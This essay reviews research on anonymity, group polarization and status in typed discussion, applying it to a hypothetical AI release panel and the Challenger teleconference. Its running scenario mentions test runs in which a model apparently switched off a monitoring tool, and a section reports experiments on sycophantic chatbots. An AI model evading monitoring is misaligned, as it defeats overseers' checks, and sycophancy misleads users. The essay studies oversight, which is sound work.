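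Postmes and Lea use the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) to explain these mixed results. Deindividuation is the older idea that people lost in a crowd stop monitoring themselves and ignore the usual norms. According to the SIDE model, they start to think of themselves as group members rather than individuals, and so may follow the group's norms more closely.

The model describes two effects of anonymity that pull in opposite directions. Anonymity lowers accountability: if nobody can trace a remark, nobody can punish its author, so a member is freer to resist pressure. It also hides what makes each member different. People then see themselves and the others as interchangeable examples of the group, and the group's norms weigh more heavily with them. SIDE researchers call this depersonalization. (Kiesler and colleagues used the same word for something else, losing sight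 of the reader.)

Anonymity strengthens the norm if members accept it as their own, but helps them escape it if they feel that others are imposing it. If members have no shared identity, depersonalization should make little difference.

Suppose the five reviewers think of themselves as people who get good models released on time. If the evaluator shares that outlook, anonymity may make three odd runs in 200 seem too trivial for "people like us" to delay a release. If the evaluator sees it as the chair's outlook rather than their own, anonymity should make it easier to object. If all five instead take pride in finding what others miss, anonymity could make the whole panel look harder for problems.

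The meta-analysis of the 12 studies did not test this explanation, but Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, combined 23 relevant results from 13 articles. Anonymity slightly increased conformity (average correlation 0.16). The effect was larger when people knew that another group existed (0.22) than when they didn't (0.10). Anonymity might therefore increase conformity more in a panel that sees itself as defending the company against outside critics.

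The type of anonymity also mattered. Hiding members' pictures had a correlation of 0.33 with conformity, while putting people in separate rooms or withholding personal details had almost none. Colleagues already know one another's faces, so removing their names from a chat may not have the same effect. In one experiment that Huang and Li describe, anonymity weakened conformity in groups whose identity came from their individual members and strengthened it in groups whose identity came from a shared category. This suggests that depersonalization is less of a risk for a board whose members know each other well than for a panel of strangers who have only the company in common.

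### Expert reviewers at a conference

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide to people with real responsibilities. The experiment took place at a 2022 AI conference, where experts scored research papers and then discussed them over time on a typed forum. The researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two conditions, each with 289 reviewers. Reviewers could see the names of the others judging the same paper in only one condition.

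Anonymous reviewers wrote an average of 0.53 posts per paper they reviewed, compared with 0.46 for named reviewers, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase came almost entirely from senior researchers, who averaged 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Junior researchers, whom anonymity should protect most, averaged 0.58 when anonymous and 0.57 when named.

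Among junior and senior reviewers combined, those who were anonymous did not report feeling freer to express an opinion. They rated their comfort in doing so at 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, while named reviewers rated theirs at 4.10, a gap that could easily be chance. Fewer than a quarter of reviewers answered the survey. Anonymity didn't make reviewers ruder either. A language model that scored the posts for politeness gave the two groups averages of 3.73 and 3.71 out of 5.

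Seniority had somewhat less influence on the final decisions when reviewers were anonymous. The trial can't show whether those decisions were better, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. The conference accepted 36.0% of papers in the anonymous condition and 36.7% in the other.

The organizers could see every reviewer's name in both conditions, so junior reviewers who cared mainly about the organizers' opinion had the same reasons for caution either way. The trial tests whether hiding names from colleagues helps, but the junior evaluator is worried about what the person in charge thinks.

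### Guessing who wrote a comment

Anonymity protects people only if others can't work out who they are. After running more than 200 anonymous meetings, Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, noticed that participants spent their breaks trying to work out who had said what. They then asked members of 32 small groups to identify who had written comments in a brainstorming session. Members did better than chance, especially with humorous comments and when they had received more communication from the others beforehand, but most of their guesses were wrong. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, had earlier studied seven groups with a long history of working together and found that only about 12% of guesses were right, with a range of 1 to 29%.

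These figures suggest that ordinary opinions, such as a worry that a deadline looks tight, stay fairly anonymous even among colleagues. The evaluator's message would be much easier to trace, because only someone from the testing team is likely to know about the three runs, and the panel has one such member. Removing the evaluator's name would therefore not protect them.

Wrong guesses about who wrote a comment also do harm. Hayne and colleagues note that a comment can gain or lose weight because readers credit it to the wrong person. If the evaluator left out the details to avoid recognition and wrote only that the monitoring results looked doubtful, the panel might attribute the remark to the outside assessor and dismiss it as an outsider's habitual caution. The evaluator would then have given up the most persuasive part of the message, even though leaving out details does not reliably prevent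 recognition.

### An AI that speaks for the junior

Revoicing hides more than a member's name. The AI posts the member's message as its own, so the others don't learn that one of them disagrees. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four. They randomly made three members of each group seniors and the fourth a junior. The group chat showed these ranks but no names.

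The groups chose which employee to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Written instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually started out in a minority of one. To make disagreement feel risky, the researchers let the seniors decide whether the junior should get a bonus and told the juniors that their pay depended on this decision, although everyone eventually received the same amount.

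Each group made one decision without AI and one with it, spending 20 minutes on each. In half the groups, an agent built on GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight turns, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the agent did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. Mixing these with the agent's own counterarguments was meant to stop the seniors from telling which messages came from the junior. Only the junior knew about the private channel.

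The table shows the juniors' average results, with the first three rows on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it.

| Juniors' results | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and revoicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
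| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Revoicing made juniors feel less safe and more marginalized than having no AI. After accounting for outliers, Lee and colleagues estimate that it lowered juniors' psychological safety by 1.40 points. Juniors' satisfaction with the group's final choice averaged 3.25 with revoicing and 5.08 with counterarguments alone. Seniors' ratings of safety and the process hardly changed between conditions.

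Lee and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that revoicing increased participation. Juniors typed more characters but didn't send more messages, and the increase was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences.

Interviews suggest why the protection backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors who ignored the AI's own counterargument weren't dismissing a junior's opinion, and the junior was no longer the only one disagreeing. But when they ignored a junior's message that the AI had revoiced, the junior watched the group dismiss a personal opinion and couldn't defend it without revealing who wrote it. Some seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted during the discussion, which made it less credible.

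The private channel was also hard to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its next turn, when their point might no longer be relevant. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Another participant asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

In a companion position paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that designers have confused anonymity with authenticity. Hiding who is speaking may protect people from retaliation, but it also takes away their credit for the idea and their sense of ownership. Lee and Lee add that powerful members may reinforce their own position by rebutting an AI's objection.

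The experiment gives a good reason not to assume that revoicing helps, but only 12 juniors used the private channel. Their disagreement was scripted, and neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment couldn't measure decision quality. The seniors might also have paid more attention if they had known that some of the AI's messages came from a colleague. Lee and colleagues didn't include a group in which the junior's messages appeared as anonymous human ones, so they couldn't tell whether the problem came from the AI label or from the loss of authorship.

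A newer model would probably paraphrase better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. That might fix the tone, but it wouldn't help when a senior ignores a message because an AI posted it.

On the safety panel, reviewers would have a better reason to discount the AI. People can judge a counterargument about whom to promote on its merits, whoever makes it, but a factual claim that the model switched off a monitoring tool needs evidence, and the safety case contains none. The security engineer would reasonably ask where the AI had got the claim. Answering would expose the evaluator, but if the AI refused, the panel might conclude that it had made the runs up. If it asked a vaguer question, such as whether the monitoring is reliable, someone could easily answer with a reassuring sentence from the safety case.

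### Candour and an accountable record

The best argument for anonymity is the harm that silence can do. If the evaluator says nothing, the panel approves a model that it should have held back, and a record of who said what does little to make up for that. The panel can check the three runs without knowing who reported them, provided that someone can open the test logs. When Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers and organizers what should decide a conference's policy on names, the respondents gave the most importance to reviewers feeling safe to express opinions.

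Names can also expose reviewers to outside pressure. In the same survey, 12 of 167 people said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's names. Some said a paper's authors had learned the names and then pressed for a favourable review. A product team waiting for a release decision would have a similar motive to press reviewers for approval.

Those who want names on the record can reply that a safety decision depends on questioning people. The panel needs to ask the evaluator whether the three runs involved the same task, and how anyone knows that the tool hadn't really crashed. If the model later causes harm, investigators will need to find out who knew about the runs and who dismissed them. Anonymity would also let a chair press for approval without taking responsibility for it. Lee and colleagues warn that a majority could use anonymity in this way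 to strengthen its hold. Anonymity may not even restrain the powerful, since some of the conference reviewers reported that well-known researchers had revealed themselves in anonymous discussions to get their way.

For factual findings, an accountable record seems better than anonymity. Anonymity gives the evaluator little protection, and the panel can easily dismiss an unsourced claim. The testing team could instead file the three runs as evidence, with the logs attached, before the panel meets. The panel would then have a source to question, and the evaluator wouldn't have to raise the finding alone in front of the chair.

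A rating of how serious the runs are doesn't reveal its author the way the runs themselves do, so the five reviewers could submit their first ratings without names. Someone outside the panel could keep a list of who gave which rating, much as the conference organizers could see names that the reviewers couldn't. Some respondents to Rastogi and colleagues' survey proposed revealing names after the discussion, but the trial didn't test that. Revealing them later would spare the evaluator pressure during the meeting, though a reviewer who expects the chair to read the list the next morning may be just as cautious.

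## Does discussion on a screen push a group towards extremes?

If anonymous members follow their group's norms more closely, as the SIDE model suggests, the group may drift further in the direction it already favoured. Psychologists call this group polarization. After discussion, a group that leans slightly towards taking a risk tends to favour a larger one, and a group that leans towards caution tends to become more cautious. Researchers have found this repeatedly since the 1960s in groups that meet in person. Typing seems to strengthen polarization when members can't see each other, but the evidence comes from a small number of laboratory experiments.

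In politics, polarization usually means that two camps move apart. In group polarization, the members of a single group move together.

### Measuring the shift

Suppose the five reviewers privately rate the risk of releasing the model from 1 (negligible) to 9 (severe), before and after they discuss it. The midpoint is 5. The table shows their first ratings and two ways the discussion could turn out.

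| | Before | After, polarized | After, converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Security engineer | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Lawyer | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Outside assessor | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Junior evaluator | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Distance of mean below midpoint | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

In the middle column, the whole panel has moved a point further from the midpoint in the direction it already leaned, but the reviewers disagree as much as before. In the last column, they agree more closely but the mean has not moved, so they have converged without polarizing.

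Sia, Tan and Wei (1996), in *Will Distributed GSS Groups Make More Extreme Decisions?*, used two measures that researchers often report together. Preference change compares members' private positions before and after the meeting. Choice shift compares their first positions with what the group decides. If Iᵢ is a member's first position, Pᵢ the same member's position afterwards, G the group's decision and n the number of members, then:

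Preference change = |Σ(Pᵢ − Iᵢ)| ÷ n

Choice shift = |Σ(G − Iᵢ)| ÷ n

In the polarized column, preference change is 1.0. If that panel settled on a joint rating of 3, its choice shift would be 1.4. Choice shift is usually larger than preference change, which suggests that some members go along with a decision they don't fully agree with.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a panel that moved from 4.4 to 5.4 would also score 1.0. These formulas measure how far a group moved, but a reader still has to check whether it moved outwards.

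An extreme verdict can be correct. If the true risk were 2, polarization would have moved the panel closer to it. In the case of the three troubling runs, the right decision is to hold the model back, so the same shift moves the panel further from it.

### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

According to persuasive arguments theory, people arrive at a meeting knowing some of the reasons on each side. If most of them lean towards release, most of the reasons they haven't yet shared will favour release too. When the engineer says the safeguards can be trusted and the lawyer says there is little legal exposure, each gives the other one more reason to approve. Under this theory, a reason persuades people if it seems new or valid to them, so hearing it again should have little effect.

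Social comparison theory assumes that people want the group to think well of them. A reviewer who privately favoured release but assumed the others were more cautious may discover that they aren't and move towards their position. Psychologists call this the removal of pluralistic ignorance. Another reviewer may want to be slightly ahead of the rest in whatever direction the group admires, which they call one-upmanship. If everyone tries to be a little bolder than average, the group's average position becomes bolder.

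Researchers can separate the two theories by showing members one another's positions without any reasons. Social comparison depends only on the positions. If arguments also matter, the shift should grow when members add them. Sia and colleagues recount that a 1986 review by Isenberg found that both processes contributed and that arguments had the stronger effect. Later researchers doubted this, because people in meetings often use one another's arguments to justify what they already think.

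Sia and colleagues expected both processes to intensify when people couldn't see each other, because people who feel less closely watched might offer more unusual arguments and compete more openly. They expected removing names to have a similar effect, and also to let members change position without losing face. But anonymity could just as well weaken one-upmanship, since members get no credit for outdoing the others if nobody knows who did it.

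### Hiding faces and hiding names

Sia and colleagues tested these predictions on 520 students in 104 groups of five. Each group chose among business schemes that ranged from a 10% chance of a large payoff to a 90% chance of a small one. All the schemes were worth the same on average, and the researchers told the students there was no correct answer. Members of some groups sat in one room and could see each other, while partitions separated the members of other groups. Nobody could speak in either setting, because a voice would have given away who was contributing.

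The researchers also varied whether names appeared on the comments, and whether members typed only their positions or also gave reasons. Groups had up to four rounds to agree. If they failed, the researchers took the average of their positions as the decision. The table shows the average choice shift, where 1 means a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of success.

| | Positions only | Positions with arguments |
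|---|---|---|
| Same room, named | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Same room, anonymous | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| Apart, named | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Apart, anonymous | 1.09 | 1.22 |

Separated groups shifted by an average of 1.10 steps and groups in the same room by 0.73, a statistically significant difference. Kiesler and colleagues had also found larger shifts on computers in 1984, but their face-to-face groups could talk as well as see each other. Sia and colleagues did not let anyone speak in either setting, so the loss of speech can't explain their result.

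Neither anonymity nor arguments had a significant effect on choice shift overall. Sia and colleagues concluded that social comparison probably matters more than earlier researchers had believed. But each combination of conditions had only 13 groups, and their results varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of arguments.

Members' private opinions changed in a more complicated way. Among the groups that exchanged arguments, opinions changed least, by an average of 0.31 steps, when members sat together and were identified by name. Of the eight set-ups, this one is the closest to an ordinary meeting. In the other three set-ups with arguments, the average change ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 steps.

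Sia, Tan and Wei followed this with two more experiments in *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* (2002). Removing voices made no clear difference to polarization, but removing the sight of other members increased it. Anonymity also increased it. This conflicts less with the 1996 study than it seems to, because the anonymous groups that argued in one room in that study had also shifted much further than the named ones (1.18 steps against 0.43).

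In 2002 the researchers also analysed what members had typed. When people had less sense of one another's presence, they made more novel arguments and engaged in more one-upmanship. This gives some support to both theories, but because both behaviours rose together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the shift.

Video lets panel members see each other's faces, but it may not restore the feeling of being with others. Sia and colleagues suspected that this feeling is what restrains people, and in 1996 they proposed using video meetings to find out.

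### When members think of themselves as a group

Supporters of the SIDE model instead attribute the shift to members following a group norm, which can be more extreme than the group's actual average. A group should therefore drift away from the outsiders it defines itself against, towards caution if they are reckless and towards risk if they are timid. Hiding faces should strengthen the drift only if members are thinking of themselves as part of the group.

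In a 1990 experiment, Spears, Lea and Lee found that visual anonymity increased polarization only when they had made group identity salient, meaning prominent in people's minds. In *Computer-Mediated Communication, De-Individuation and Group Decision-Making*, Lea and Spears compared this social-identity account with the older idea that computers polarize groups by removing social cues and inhibitions. They also varied group salience and whether participants were isolated and anonymous, and their results fitted the social-identity account.

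The prediction did less well outside the laboratory. In *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes* (2002), Taylor and MacDonald studied geographically scattered people who discussed topics by email for two weeks. They varied how identifiable members were and how strongly members identified with the group. Their predictions about polarization and cohesion both failed, but members were less inhibited in groups where others could identify them, which gave some support to the social-identity account.

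One failed prediction doesn't refute the model. The participants may have got to know one another as individuals over the two weeks, or the researchers may not have created a strong enough group identity. But oversight teams that work by email are more like these participants than like students who type behind partitions for one session.

Group polarization is well established. It plausibly gets stronger when group members can't see each other, and several experiments support this, though most tested students on artificial tasks. The effect of anonymity is less certain because it appears in only some conditions.

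### A red team and a release board

No one in these studies was judging an AI system, so applying the findings to oversight teams is inference. A red team tries to make models fail, and its members probably lean towards alarm. A release board hears about deadlines, customers and safeguards that worked, and may lean towards approval. If the two groups discuss the same model separately, their discussions could push them in opposite directions.

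Suppose the red team's average risk rating starts at 6.4 and the board's at 4.4. If each group moves one point in the direction it already leans, they end at 7.4 and 3.4. The gap doubles from 2 points to 4, although neither group has learned anything from the other. The board may then read the red team's report as the usual pessimism, and the red team may conclude that the board never took the tests seriously.

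Some of that movement could be justified. If five red-teamers have each found a different flaw, they should become more alarmed when they compare notes, because each now has more evidence. A rise in their ratings is more worrying if they are repeating a concern they all already had. Private ratings before and after the meeting would show how far the group moved, and a list of the test results that members first heard about in the meeting would help show whether the movement was reasonable.

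The experiments may not predict how large such an effect would be, or even whether it would occur. Polarization seems to be weaker in established groups and on familiar problems, which favours a standing board over a panel that meets once to judge a new kind of model. The students were also choosing between possible gains, while a safety decision is largely about avoiding losses. People often take more risks when they face a loss, and Sia and colleagues left decisions about losses for later research.

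### AI that supplies the missing side

If groups polarize because their arguments are one-sided, an AI could supply the other side. Xia, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026) with 16 master's students in four groups of four, simulating only the added viewpoints. The groups discussed two Dutch climate policies in an online chat for 15 minutes each, with a different kind of AI for each policy. Every two and a half minutes the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted a message.

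One AI used personas, profiles of typical people based on a survey of more than 12,000 participants. It picked a persona whose view was missing from the discussion and argued from that position, citing evidence. The other AI summarized the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise. Most groups with the persona AI moved to a more moderate average position, but two of the four groups with the summarizer became more extreme. The shift was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start.

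Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive and didn't test the polarization results for statistical significance. No group held a discussion without AI, so the two groups that became more extreme with the summarizer might have done so anyway. Participants thought the personas had done more to balance the arguments than to relieve social pressure, perhaps because nobody in the group needed a simulated homeowner's approval.

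*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes an earlier trial of the idea in a student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 delegates used a tool that monitored their discussion and simulated absent stakeholders, such as the owner of a small local business. Delegates said it raised perspectives they had missed, and some of the concerns it raised made it into their final questions for an expert panel. One delegate feared it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices." The trial had no comparison group and did not measure polarization.

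The evidence that an AI can widen the range of arguments is much stronger. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and, three times, posted one that was missing. In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The bot didn't make participation more balanced, and in the second experiment people with the bot mostly felt that the discussion represented fewer perspectives. Vuk and colleagues didn't measure whether opinions became less extreme.

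Their bot could draw only on a list the researchers had compiled with help from 66 experts. A similar bot on the safety panel could not mention the three runs unless someone had given it the test logs.

Simulated panels don't behave like human ones, although testing such tools on them would be cheaper than recruiting people. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups of AI agents did not polarize under any of the baseline conditions. When their opening views were furthest apart, their agreed position moved 0.58 scale points towards the centre. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), AI groups started with about a third as much diversity of views as human groups. The human groups then converged as they deliberated, while the AI groups stayed where they were or drifted slightly apart. A procedure that keeps simulated reviewers moderate may therefore have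 no effect on human ones.

### Agreeable chatbots and individual reviewers

A reviewer may also discuss a case with a chatbot before meeting the others. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering their users, so the conversation might work like a discussion among people who already agree. Experiments so far suggest that the effect depends on how agreeable the chatbot is.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as gun control. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, others with one instructed to question them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says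 About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28 points. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

The third experiment tested the effects of validation and one-sided facts separately. The one-sided selection of facts made people more extreme, while validation only made the conversation more enjoyable. Persuasive arguments theory would predict this result if a chatbot took the place of the like-minded colleagues.

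Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that an ordinary chatbot can have the opposite effect. They gave 1,510 people a selection from 30 tasks, including investments, forecasts and moral choices, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

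The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each side moving back by about half that amount. It also made answers somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared, but the gap was no wider than without a chatbot. Of 249 experts who had predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

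The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things its user has overlooked, and for someone who leans one way, those are mostly points for the other side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than a third of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of the worst case, in which an AI that keeps affirming a hunch can make even a perfectly rational user more and more confident in it.

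Agreement alone may have little effect on people's positions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults talk with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The chatbot's agreement had no detectable effect on how extreme their positions were. Agreement may have more effect on confidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made people less willing to take responsibility, and Iyer reports that these people also felt more strongly that they were in the right. A reviewer who talks with an agreeable chatbot could therefore keep the same risk rating but be harder to persuade.

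None of these experiments had people go on to meet as a group, so the effect on a panel is a guess. Much probably depends on what the reviewers ask for. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to help argue for release is requesting the kind of one-sided facts that made people more extreme. Asking what a colleague who wanted to hold the model back would say should produce more opposing arguments, but Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the chatbot that challenged them as highly biased and the one that flattered them as neutral.

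## Do rank and expertise lose their pull on a screen?

When discussion changes the five reviewers' views, it may only bring them closer to the chair's. A status effect is extra participation or influence that a member gets from rank or standing rather than knowledge. Researchers expected typed discussion to weaken status effects, because text hides most of the signs of rank. It did in some experiments, but in others rank mattered as much on a screen as in a room, apparently because members knew one another's standing. Nearly all of these experiments date from the 1990s and used small groups that the researchers had put together.

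### The equalization hypothesis

In a meeting room, people infer rank from clothes, manner, seating and who interrupts whom. A typed remark from a junior looks much like one from a manager, so the manager's remark should carry less extra weight than it would in person. Boucher calls this prediction the "status equalization hypothesis" and traces it to Kiesler and colleagues, who had found that group members contributed more equally in typed discussions. Their groups were made up of students, though, so the finding is little evidence about rank.

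Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, set out to run the first experimental test. Each group had one high-status member and three low-status members, and made comparable decisions in person and by email. They also varied the task so that the high-status member's expertise was relevant to only some decisions.

In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first advocate, meaning the first person to argue for a particular choice. First advocates had more influence than people who spoke up later. These inequalities were greatest when the high-status member's expertise was relevant. Participation was more equal by email. To the researchers' surprise, high- and low-status members also shared the role of first advocate, which made their influence more equal.

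The finding about first advocates suggests that text could help even if everyone remembers who is in charge. If the chair opens a meeting by saying that nothing in the safety case should stop the release, anyone who disagrees has to argue against the chair's stated position. By email, the junior evaluator can write first. Having the chair speak last in person might have the same effect, but Dubrovsky and colleagues did not test that.

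Tan, Wei and colleagues (1998) ran matching experiments in Singapore and the United States for *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication*. In both countries, status had a weaker and less lasting influence in groups that communicated by computer than in groups without computer support. The groups worked on either a task with a correct answer or one that depended on their preferences. Status had more influence on the preference task, and communicating by computer reduced that influence most there.

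A release decision raises both kinds of question. If Tan and colleagues' result carries over, the chair's rank would distort the panel's judgement of how serious the three runs are more than its judgement of whether they happened. The panel would therefore benefit most from using text to discuss how serious the runs are.

### When members know one another's standing

*Participation Equality and Influence* (Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, 1993) compared three-person groups of mixed status in person and on computers. The researchers expected low-status members to participate more equally and have more influence over the decision when groups used computers, but neither happened. When members knew one another's status, the computer seemed to magnify social cues instead of reducing them.

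The researchers suggested that members used the labels to form impressions of one another. In person, a nervous manager may lose some authority and a confident junior may gain some. When a reader sees only a title and a sentence, the title may matter more.

*Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, 1995) reports three experiments in which status differences persisted in person and on computers. It concludes that status labels, and the impressions people base on them, affect participation and influence more than the medium does.

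According to expectation states theory, people use status to guess who is likely to be right and defer to that person before seeing any evidence of ability, so a label might be enough to produce deference. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes the 1972 experiment by Berger and colleagues that tested the theory. The participants were all enlisted members of the US Air Force, but the researchers led each one to believe that their partner had a different rank, such as officer. The partners were kept in separate places. The theory predicted that people who believed their partner outranked them would give up their own answer more often, although the two were equally competent. If deference works this way, it will persist even when people can't see or hear each other.

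Hollingshead's 1996 experiment, *Information Suppression and Status Persistence in Group Decision Making*, came closer to the junior evaluator's situation. Hollingshead gave the critical fact to one member and varied both status and medium. As the title indicates, the experiment adds to the evidence that status persists.

Berdahl and Craig (1995), in *Equality of participation and influence in groups*, followed 30 face-to-face groups and 30 computer groups for seven weeks. At the first meeting, members of the computer groups saw participation as more concentrated in a few people than members of the face-to-face groups did. Their impressions did not differ at the other six meetings. The study measured these impressions rather than counting messages, so the results don't directly contradict the many studies that found more equal participation on computers.

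Results on bias by social group are also mixed. In 1997, Bhappu, Griffith and Northcraft reported that electronic discussion removed this kind of bias even when members could identify one another. But Berdahl and Craig looked at the 22 groups in which one sex was in the majority, and found that members of computer groups thought the men had more influence than the women when most members were women, and less when most were men. They didn't find these differences in groups that met in person. With only 22 groups split between two media and two kinds of majority, this pattern could easily be unreliable.

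These results fit together best if the influence of status depends on whether members have one another's standing in mind as they read. A name on a message lets readers work out who wrote it, but they may not think about the writer's rank or social group unless something, such as a title, reminds them. This would explain why identifiable members could escape bias in one experiment, while members who knew one another's status did not in others. However, this explanation was formed after the fact, and the experiments also differed in group size, task and software.

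On this account, the safety panel shouldn't expect much equalization. Its members know who the chair is, and most office software shows a name, a photograph and often a job title beside each message. Text would still let the evaluator argue first, but it would do less to stop the others from discounting the argument when they see who sent it.

### Equal influence and unequal knowledge

Electronic mail reduced the effects of expertise as well as rank in Dubrovsky and colleagues' experiment. Reducing an expert's influence is a drawback if the expert is right. Straus argued more generally in 1996 that equal influence helps a group only if knowledge is not concentrated in one member.

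Suppose the risk of releasing the model deserves an 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. The evaluator, who saw the three runs, rates it 8, and the other four reviewers rate it 4. Suppose also that the panel's rating is an average weighted by each member's influence. If the evaluator has an eighth of the influence, the panel arrives at 4.5. Equal influence raises this only to 4.8. If the others recognize that the evaluator knows something they don't and give that rating half the total weight, the panel arrives at 6.

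Removing the chair's advantage therefore closes very little of the gap. It would help more on a question where each reviewer knew a different part of the answer, such as how the model's security, legal and technical risks add up. (Better still, the other four would learn about the runs and change their own ratings, which depends on whether groups pool the facts that only one member holds.)

Since labels have such an effect, a panel could try using them to show expertise. The software could show "ran the monitoring tests" next to the evaluator's name and leave out the job grade. Weisband and colleagues did not test whether such a label would make a group defer to the right person, though their results give some reason to think that people would notice it.

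### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. They feared that the rubber O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints, would harden in the cold and seal too slowly. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). After that flight, the engineers had found blackened grease between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the first seal.

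The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. It listed 34 participants in the final teleconference: 14 at Thiokol's plant in Utah, 15 at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and 5 at the launch site in Florida. They ranged from a senior vice-president to an associate engineer. They could hear one another and look at charts Thiokol had faxed, but they had no video.

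Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Kilminster asked to leave the call for five minutes.

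Thiokol muted its end for about half an hour. In the room in Utah, two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he realized that he wasn't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody polled him. (In his own account, published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalled that Mason had asked for a "management decision" as soon as the line went mute.)

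When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, NASA's shuttle project manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed. According to Mulloy and Hardy, nobody answered. During the caucus, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had urged Mulloy and Reinartz to delay the launch. He argued for a delay again after the call, without success. Four senior officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and its seven crew members died.

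The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Rank therefore mattered both between the managers and the engineers and between NASA and its contractor. Lund had both rank and expertise, and gave different answers depending on which one Mason asked him to use. He said the burden of proof had shifted during the call so that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

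The managers overrode the engineers face to face, so the case doesn't show that a remote link made the engineers less persuasive. The link mattered because it hid the argument from the NASA officials. If they had been in Utah, they might have seen Thompson get up with his notepad, and would have known that the engineers still objected. Asking for disagreement on an open line, after the engineers' own managers had announced the decision, did not reveal those objections.

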